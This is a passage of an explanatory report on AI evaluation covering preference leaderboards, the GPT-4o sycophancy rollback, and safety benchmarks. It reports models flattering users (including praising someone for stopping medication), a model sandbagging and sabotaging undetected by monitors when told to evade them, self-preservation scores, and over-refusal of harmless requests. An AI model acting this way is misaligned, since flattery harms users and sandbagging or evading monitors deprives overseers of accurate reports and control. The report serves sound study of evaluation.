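| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

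The raw ranking agreed best with six of the seven benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that adjustment made the ranking worse. For every benchmark, the 95% interval for the change in agreement includes zero, and with only 10 to 38 models in common, a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. The seven tests also aren't independent, because they share many models and the Epoch index is itself built from benchmark results. The comparison with the main index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their moves, the two most striking, were corrections.

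In the raw column, the votes correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch index, although a vote and an exam are very different methods in Campbell and Fiske's terms. Compar:IA's raw ranking correlated only slightly more strongly with Arena's, at 0.79 for 49 models, even though both sites use the same method and claim to measure the same thing. Voters seem to respond to much of what makes a model good at exams. However, the figures come from different sets of models, and a general factor could also produce high correlations.

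A plausible explanation for the lack of improvement is that some answers are longer because they are more complete, not because they are padded. Suppose a visitor asks how to descale a coffee machine, and one model adds a warning that vinegar damages some seals. Its answer is longer and better, and it wins the vote. The regression includes the answer's length but not the usefulness of the warning, so it raises the weight for length and attributes less of the win to the model. If good models often write longer answers for reasons like this, style control removes some of what they earned for useful content along with any advantage from padding.

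Better-rated models on Compar:IA used more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60 between a model's average formatting and its raw rating. This could be because formatting itself wins votes or because better models organize their answers better. Li and colleagues acknowledged the same problem in 2024 and hoped to run randomized trials. Such a trial would isolate the effect of formatting by showing people identical text with and without bold passages and headers. A trial for length would be harder to design because lengthening an answer changes its content.

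Until someone runs such trials, the raw ranking better describes what visitors chose. The adjusted ranking estimates what they would have chosen had the measured features been equal, assuming the regression is right. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Style became a public controversy in April 2025, when Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version was different from the one people could download.

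Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about LLMs. Meta did attribute the rating of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version" in its launch text, which Willison also quotes, but it mentioned the rating while praising Maverick's performance for its cost, and a reader could easily take it for the released model's result. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions at the time, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Arena changed its policy afterwards.

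Arena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that many models had similar scores, so a drop of 30 places makes the difference in votes sound larger than it was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the released model ranked 15th of the 101 models then on the Epoch index. The two lists contain different models, but neither suggests that the released version was close to second best in capability or preference.

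The votes for the experimental version were real, and second place could be a valid measure of its appeal in short chats. The error was to apply that result to another product. The two rankings also don't show how much of the difference came from emoticons and length, because Meta may have changed other things between the versions. Voters can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in the same month.

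### Private tests and the best of many versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before launching Llama 4. Google had tested ten private models between January and March 2025. A developer could release the version that scored best without publishing the other scores. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena replied to the paper, and it had its own reputation to defend.

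Each score contains random error because it rests on a limited number of votes. The highest score among several versions is likely to be high partly by chance, so on average it overstates that version's strength. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena correctly replied that the scores' margins of error overlapped, but this doesn't answer the objection. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With errors that large, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. More votes shrink the error. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it expects that gain to disappear as new visitors vote on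 the released model.

Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, though they report both a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and one of about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. That objection seems right, but if the versions do differ, choosing the best one produces a gain that will remain after new votes. Two distinct versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and a developer who tests both can keep the one that voters prefer.

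Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence if the ranking is meant to measure preference, since visitors do like the chosen version more. The defence is weaker if the ranking is read as a general measure of quality, because 27 attempts give a developer many chances to find a style that suits Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues want private versions to be limited and every score to be published. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison thought that Arena's first replies avoided the main point, which was that hidden results encourage developers to keep trying.

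The two sides also disagreed about who receives Arena's data. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the comparisons and that the critics had put the share at 8.8%. The published study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number, so the dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

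Access to Arena data can help a developer's model win comparisons. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an LLM judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment didn't measure a gain in human votes.

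### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from a historical set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the model in first place, from one preview version of GPT-4 Turbo to another.

In both votes, the second-placed model lost to much weaker opponents, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large influence in the Bradley–Terry model because a vote changes a model's estimated strength in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If the predicted chance of winning is 95%, a win raises the estimate by 0.05 units and a loss lowers it by 0.95, 19 times as much.

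This result is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The result shows that the two leading models were practically tied, which a reader could also learn from a margin of error. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. The MT-Bench ranking was much sturdier, and changing first place required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. MT-Bench uses 80 carefully chosen questions and expert voters, but it also compared only six models.

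People can also manipulate the ranking deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and others in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### Whose preferences?

Two models can also tie when voters disagree strongly, with half preferring one and half preferring the other. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Arena. The average correlation between a person's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one was 0.04. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

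The data can't support such a strong conclusion. These people submitted 59 different prompts on average, and the dataset contains 20 models. With about one vote per prompt, each model appeared in roughly six of a typical person's comparisons. A win rate based on six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so individual rankings would differ greatly even if everyone had the same taste.

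The choice of formula also had a large effect. With Elo ratings, which start every model at 1,000 and change slightly after each vote, the average correlation for the same people and votes rose to 0.43. Elo's small steps keep a model with few comparisons near the starting point, whereas the Bradley–Terry model can give it an extreme strength after one or two lucky wins. Gârbacea and colleagues interpret the lower Bradley–Terry correlation as greater sensitivity to personal taste, but greater sensitivity to noise would also lower it. To distinguish the two, researchers could split each person's votes in half and check whether the halves agree with each other more than with other people's votes.

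There is some evidence that people's tastes really differ. When the researchers predicted each person's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts, the error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than when they predicted the average rating for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 people and used the same 18 to choose the design of the prediction model, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

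### LLM judges in place of voters

Collecting votes takes time, so many developers ask an LLM to choose the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with the Berkeley students in 76% to 81% of the comparisons they checked, about as often as Arena's voters did. This suggests that an LLM judge from early 2024 could substitute for an expert about as well as a member of the public could.

LLM judges have biases of their own. Some favour whichever answer appears in a particular position. An evaluator can detect this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. People on Compar:IA showed no such bias, choosing the first answer 49.94% of the time. Judges can also favour longer answers. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, corrected for length with a regression before Arena did, and Li and colleagues adapted the idea for human votes.

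An LLM judge may also prefer answers from its own family of models. Chiang and colleagues' figures show no sign of this for GPT-4, which preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b in 78.8% of comparisons, less often than the voters or either expert did. One pair of models is too little evidence to rule out the bias. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using judges from several developers, as HELM Capabilities does.

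Rankings based on an LLM's verdicts aren't clearly more or less stable than rankings based on human votes. Huang and colleagues had to remove nine of 49,938 LLM verdicts to change first place on Chatbot Arena, compared with two human votes. On MT-Bench, removing 40 of 2,400 LLM verdicts was enough, a smaller share than they had to remove of the human experts' verdicts.

A judge also has to assess whether an answer is correct, and an open-ended conversation has no answer key like the one that helped DeepSeek-V3 in Chandak and colleagues' test. Agreement with human voters can't reveal the errors a judge misses if the voters miss the same ones. A judge that favors bold headings and confident explanations, as voters do, will agree with them more often, even when both choose the wrong answer. Developers who want a judge for factual questions therefore need to compare it with experts who have checked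 the facts, as the Berkeley students did, and not only with voters.

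## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: preferred by users, withdrawn for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly because people who had tried it liked it. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reports that a user known as Pliny compared the system prompts from before and after the change. The old prompt included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one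 included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

CNN (2025) collected examples that users had posted. One user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT replied that this was "not 'wrong'" and showed what the user valued. Another said they had stopped taking their medication, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." Gerken reports in the BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that the medication story comes from a Reddit post and that OpenAI declined to comment on it. Screenshots like these can't show how often the model behaved this way, but OpenAI described similar behaviour, writing that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

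### How approval can produce flattery

OpenAI first trains a model to predict text and then to imitate good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

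A simplified version with two signals shows how this can go wrong:

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user feedback

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from user feedback, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback gets 20% of the weight and the main reward gets the rest, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If user feedback gets 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described a similar problem, saying that the changes in the update together weakened a primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

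Users also press thumbs-up or thumbs-down before they know how the advice turned out. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its early assessment in a later statement was that changes to memory and training data may also have contributed. Neither statement describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal to measure how much of the flattery came from it.

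### The checks before release

One of the checks was an *A/B test*, in which a company gives a new version of a product to some of its users, normally chosen at random, and compares them with users of the old version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. Unlike a vote on Arena, an A/B test can measure whether people who are using the product for their own purposes come back.

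The statistics are simple. If a share p₁ of n₁ users return to the old version and a share p₂ of n₂ users return to the new one, then:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

If 60% of 10,000 users return to the old version and 62% of another 10,000 return to the new one, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the two-point difference is probably real. But even with a million users, the test wouldn't show whether people returned because the new version helped them or because it praised them.

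| Check | What it covered | Axis | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | mostly capability | generally good |
| Safety tests | mainly harm by malicious users, also questions about suicide and health | safety | good enough to proceed |
| Expert spot checks | how the model feels to use, and its fit with OpenAI's stated principles | preference and safety, by judgement | some testers found it slightly off |
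| A/B test | ratings, choices and use by a small group of users | preference | users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail from interviews with over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI made many candidate versions and A/B tested the best few. Users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

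The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published principles discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. A vague sense that something is off would be a weak reason to reject a model if other evidence contradicted it, but in this case none did. Users would probably have liked a flattering model too, so their approval was not evidence against the testers' concern. The safety tests didn't help much either, because they mostly covered users who wanted to harm others, while flattery put the users themselves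 at risk.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as HH was released, even though the test group had liked it. An average can hide a minority who strongly dislike a change, and people may judge a flattering reply differently when they see it in someone else's screenshot than when it is about their own ideas. The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored.

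### What flattering advice does to people

The A/B test didn't measure how the flattery affected users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in controlled experiments. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed a user's actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts where the community had judged against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% because of how the posts were chosen, so it doesn't show how often an individual friend would take the poster's side.

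The comparison with humans is more informative for 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. These rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the requests.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

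| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For people's own conflicts, the 95% interval for the sycophantic version's effect on willingness to make amends ran from −0.75 to −0.22, and the interval for its effect on rated response quality ran from 0.27 to 0.66. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. The sycophantic version made people less willing to repair a relationship, but it scored higher on quality and intention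 to return, the ratings that resemble OpenAI's A/B measures.

The experiments compare endorsement with criticism and have no neutral group, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to feel they were right. Apart from the messages, the results are intentions that participants stated after a single conversation.

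### Warmth and agreement

Not everything users liked about the update was a fault. Many people want a friendly chatbot, and someone who is grieving may need comfort more than correction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose among several personalities.

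Cheng and colleagues' first experiment suggests that warmth and sycophancy can be separated. Half the replies in each group were warm and informal, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, whereas endorsement had a large effect on both. Making a flattering model sound colder is therefore unlikely to help, and a developer may be able to keep a friendly tone while still having the model say when the user is wrong.

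Agreement isn't always a fault either, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning that a model validates something it should correct, qualify or resist. They examined three sets of human preference data, using an LLM to rate how agreeable each response was:

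gap = share of pairs where the preferred response was more agreeable − share where it was less agreeable

The gap in favor of the more agreeable response was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. The averages support this, but for invalid moral or interpersonal claims the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims, by 2.3 points. Whether preference data favor flattery seems to depend a good deal on who the annotators are and how they are instructed.

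*ELEPHANT* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of flattery in responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice, taken from other preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models were small and learned from prepared datasets rather than ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of its update.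 But it suggests that a model would still be sycophantic if its developer removed user feedback from training.

Models can also become sycophantic when an LLM replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an LLM judge whose scoring instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played these values down.

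### Tests for sycophancy since the incident

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give spot checks more weight. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. The company also planned an early test phase for users who want to give feedback.

GPT-5's system card, the safety report released with the model, gives the first results. On a fixed set of prompts, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A/B tests had also favoured HH, but this time OpenAI measured whether the replies were sycophantic as well. OpenAI reported these figures about its own models, and Anthropic was likewise describing its own when it said, as quoted by the Associated Press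 (2026), that its latest models were "the least sycophantic of any to date".

Such claims are hard to compare because the tests count different things as sycophancy. The table gives the scores Yang and colleagues found for each of the three models after its first stage of training, when it could only continue text, and in its finished form.

| Test | What counts as sycophancy | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
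|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
| Perez opinion test | siding with the user's stated views | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | validating the user, avoiding direct advice or accepting the user's framing | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

Training made all three models less sycophantic on SycEval and more sycophantic on the other two tests. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the tests have poor convergent validity as measures of a single construct, sycophancy. Standing by a correct answer in mathematics or medicine may be a different ability from disagreeing with someone's politics or their view of a quarrel. A developer who reports only one of these scores could truthfully announce an improvement while another kind of sycophancy gets worse.

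None of the three tests gives the model a memory of earlier conversations, which many chatbots now have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own test, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages from invented people. Each message contains a claim that the researchers labelled in advance, for example as invalid or contested. An LLM judge counts a response as a failure only if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting. The judge agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

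SycoDrift found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A long, impersonal text in the same place slightly lowered it, so the extra length doesn't explain the increase. In 2025 OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. SycoDrift provides some evidence of one, though its users were invented. Its results suggest that a test run without a user profile will underestimate how often a chatbot flatters the people it has the most information about.

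## Safety benchmarks that track capability or reward refusal

OpenAI's release tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o partly because none of them measured it. A safety test can also mislead when a model scores well because it knows more than its rivals, or because it refuses to help with anything that sounds risky.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how closely safety scores follow capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

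### How much of a safety score is capability

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible along one line:

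capability score = sum over benchmarks of (weight × rescaled score)

If there were only two benchmarks and they correlated positively, each would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4, and a model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second would score 0. In the real data, this score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

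Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark, with the results scored so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. They called any correlation below 0.40 low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
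|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | conversation that an LLM judge likes | 0.79 |
| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | winning visitors' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
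| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge that could help with a weapon | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Their list includes GPQA, a difficult science test, and QuALITY, a difficult reading test, because researchers use them to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. It is unsurprising that scores on these two tests track capability. The results for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are more informative, because people often cite those benchmarks as evidence about a model's morals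 or honesty.

The distinction between "low" and "high" correlations is also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7, so the study can't reliably separate a benchmark at 0.33 from one at 0.46.

The researchers consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because larger models score worse on it. That is correct, but WMDP's correlation with capability (−0.88) is about as strong as QuALITY's (0.89). Both benchmarks mostly test knowledge, and WMDP gives lower scores to models that know more. This is reasonable for a test of dangerous knowledge, though it means the score shows little about how a model behaves.

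Sometimes the formula alone decides whether a score tracks capability. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which they count as part of safety. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of (accuracy × (1 − accuracy)) at each level of confidence

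A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of its score is 0, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Another model is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time. It is slightly overconfident, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.0025 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.0925. Across the chat models, ranking by Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, compared with 0.20 for ranking by the calibration part alone.

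### Does the correlation matter?

A property can be worth having even if it improves just because models become more capable. If larger models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are better off, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve with capability. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling alone won't solve, and that developers shouldn't claim credit for safety work when they have only trained a more capable model.

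Testing is still useful despite both conclusions. Even with a correlation of 0.81, individual models can fall well below the trend, which matters to anyone choosing one of them.

The correlation could also arise because developers that spend the most on capability also spend the most on safety training, which would raise both scores without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Among these models, capability still correlated with TruthfulQA scores at 0.70 and with sycophancy test scores at −0.66, so differences in chat training can't fully explain those two results.

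A developer can misread scores on BBQ, the bias test that Desai and colleagues found to depend heavily on general capability. Ren and colleagues found that scores correlated with capability at 0.77 on questions where the passage contained the answer, and at −0.37 on questions where it didn't. BBQ's creators had included the answerable questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind still presented higher accuracy on them as a safety result.

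### One alignment factor or one judge

Desai and colleagues later found that safety benchmarks agree poorly with one another. Petrova and Burden (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Pressure Reveals Character*, where they tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to accepting shutdown. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan mentions having worked with a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and Petrova and Burden concluded that alignment may be as unified as capability. The main exception was self-preservation, where models with higher scores tended to be less aligned overall.

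The two results may be compatible. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks from many research teams, with different formats and scorers. Petrova and Burden used one style of scenario, one scale from 1 to 5 and one main judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Any trait that this judge tends to score highly, such as a careful tone, would raise a model's scores on all the behaviours. Part of the alignment factor could therefore be what Campbell and Fiske call a method effect. Testing this would require scoring the same behaviours in a different way.

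Petrova and Burden compared the judge with people on 50 scenarios. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84, but the judge and the people often disagreed about which faults a response contained. Claude models took first, second and fourth place. An additional analysis found negligible bias towards them, although Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. These findings could both be right, because choosing between two replies is a different task from applying a checklist.

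The factor could also just be general capability. Petrova and Burden regard alignment as distinct from capability, and cite MASK, a benchmark on which honesty did not correlate with general capability. In their own ranking, Alibaba's four Qwen3 models scored higher the larger they were, from 3.31 for the smallest to 3.77 for the largest. But Mistral Large 3 came last of all the models with 2.92, below Mistral's medium and small models, so size can't explain the whole ranking.

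### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a benchmark made only of harmful requests, regardless of what it knows. The table compares four imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
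| Refuses any request with an alarming word | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Considers what the user is asking for | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |

XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often models refuse harmless requests. Both contain requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse. XSTest also includes harmful requests, so a model can't score well by answering everything.

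Desai and colleagues found that real models often resemble the third row. A plain average of the two scores rewards models that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it gives equal weight to refusing a harmless question and granting a harmful one. Few people would accept that weighting for questions about explosives.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, plots the rate of safe completions and helpfulness on legitimate requests on one chart. Safe completions are responses that OpenAI's policies allow, so a model can pass by giving general safety information instead of refusing. OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that Astra improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Astra was also less likely to add judgmental caveats to harmless answers. Extra caution alone couldn't produce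 this result, so it is better evidence of safety than a high refusal rate would be.

OpenAI built its main safety set around conversations where its existing models responded poorly, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on a random 5% of prompts, and an evaluator keeps only the prompts on which the old one failed. The old model scores 0% on this set and the new one about 95%, although they are equally safe.

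OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its test of fixed jailbreak prompts. It expected earlier models to do worse because attacker programs had written the prompts to defeat those models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. Those prompts test whether Astra's resistance extends to attacks it hasn't trained on, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

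### What a model could do, tends to do and can do in a product

People use "safety evaluation" for tests of at least three things. The first is dangerous capability, meaning what a model could do if someone misused it or it pursued a harmful aim. The second is propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when it has the opportunity. The third is what a deployed product allows when its filters and monitors are working.

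Anthropic made this distinction when it and OpenAI tested each other's models. It wanted to know what harmful actions a model might attempt, and did not try to measure how often the opportunity would arise or whether the attempt would succeed.

Refusing a dangerous question is a success in a test of propensity, but it prevents a test of capability such as WMDP from measuring whether the model can answer.

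OpenAI reports these results separately for Astra:

| Question | What OpenAI examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What could the model do? | ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws | reached "Critical", the first OpenAI model to do so |
| What does it tend to do? | a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol |
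| How well does the model resist misuse on its own? | jailbreaks with production safeguards switched off | more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How does it do with a safeguard added? | conversations where signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually | significant gains on every set |

Astra is therefore more dangerous than its predecessor in one sense and better behaved in another. A simplified formula shows how the parts combine:

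harmful outcomes per task = chance of an attempt × chance of success × chance that safeguards miss it

Suppose an old model attempts something harmful in 2 of 10,000 tasks and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Without safeguards, it causes 0.2 harmful outcomes per 10,000 tasks. A new model with half the propensity makes 1 attempt per 10,000 tasks but succeeds 50% of the time, so it causes 0.5 harmful outcomes, or 2.5 times as much harm. A monitor that stops 80% of the new model's attempts would reduce this to 0.1. This invented example ignores many kinds of behaviour that OpenAI's flags cover.

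The three parts also affect one another, because a more capable model may be better at avoiding the monitor. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When evaluators told Astra to evade detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's internal monitors. It could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in an evaluation, without being caught. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, the opposite effect of cheating, which a later section covers.

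OpenAI also describes Astra as "better aligned" than its predecessor. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects that counting flags in everyday tasks can't support such a broad claim, and that OpenAI should write "better on the evals" if that is what it means. This criticism of the wording is fair. Halving the flags in 54,000 coding tasks is still useful evidence about coding tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about rare situations in which a model has a lot to gain from misbehaving. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

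### Measuring safety with votes, prompts and attacks

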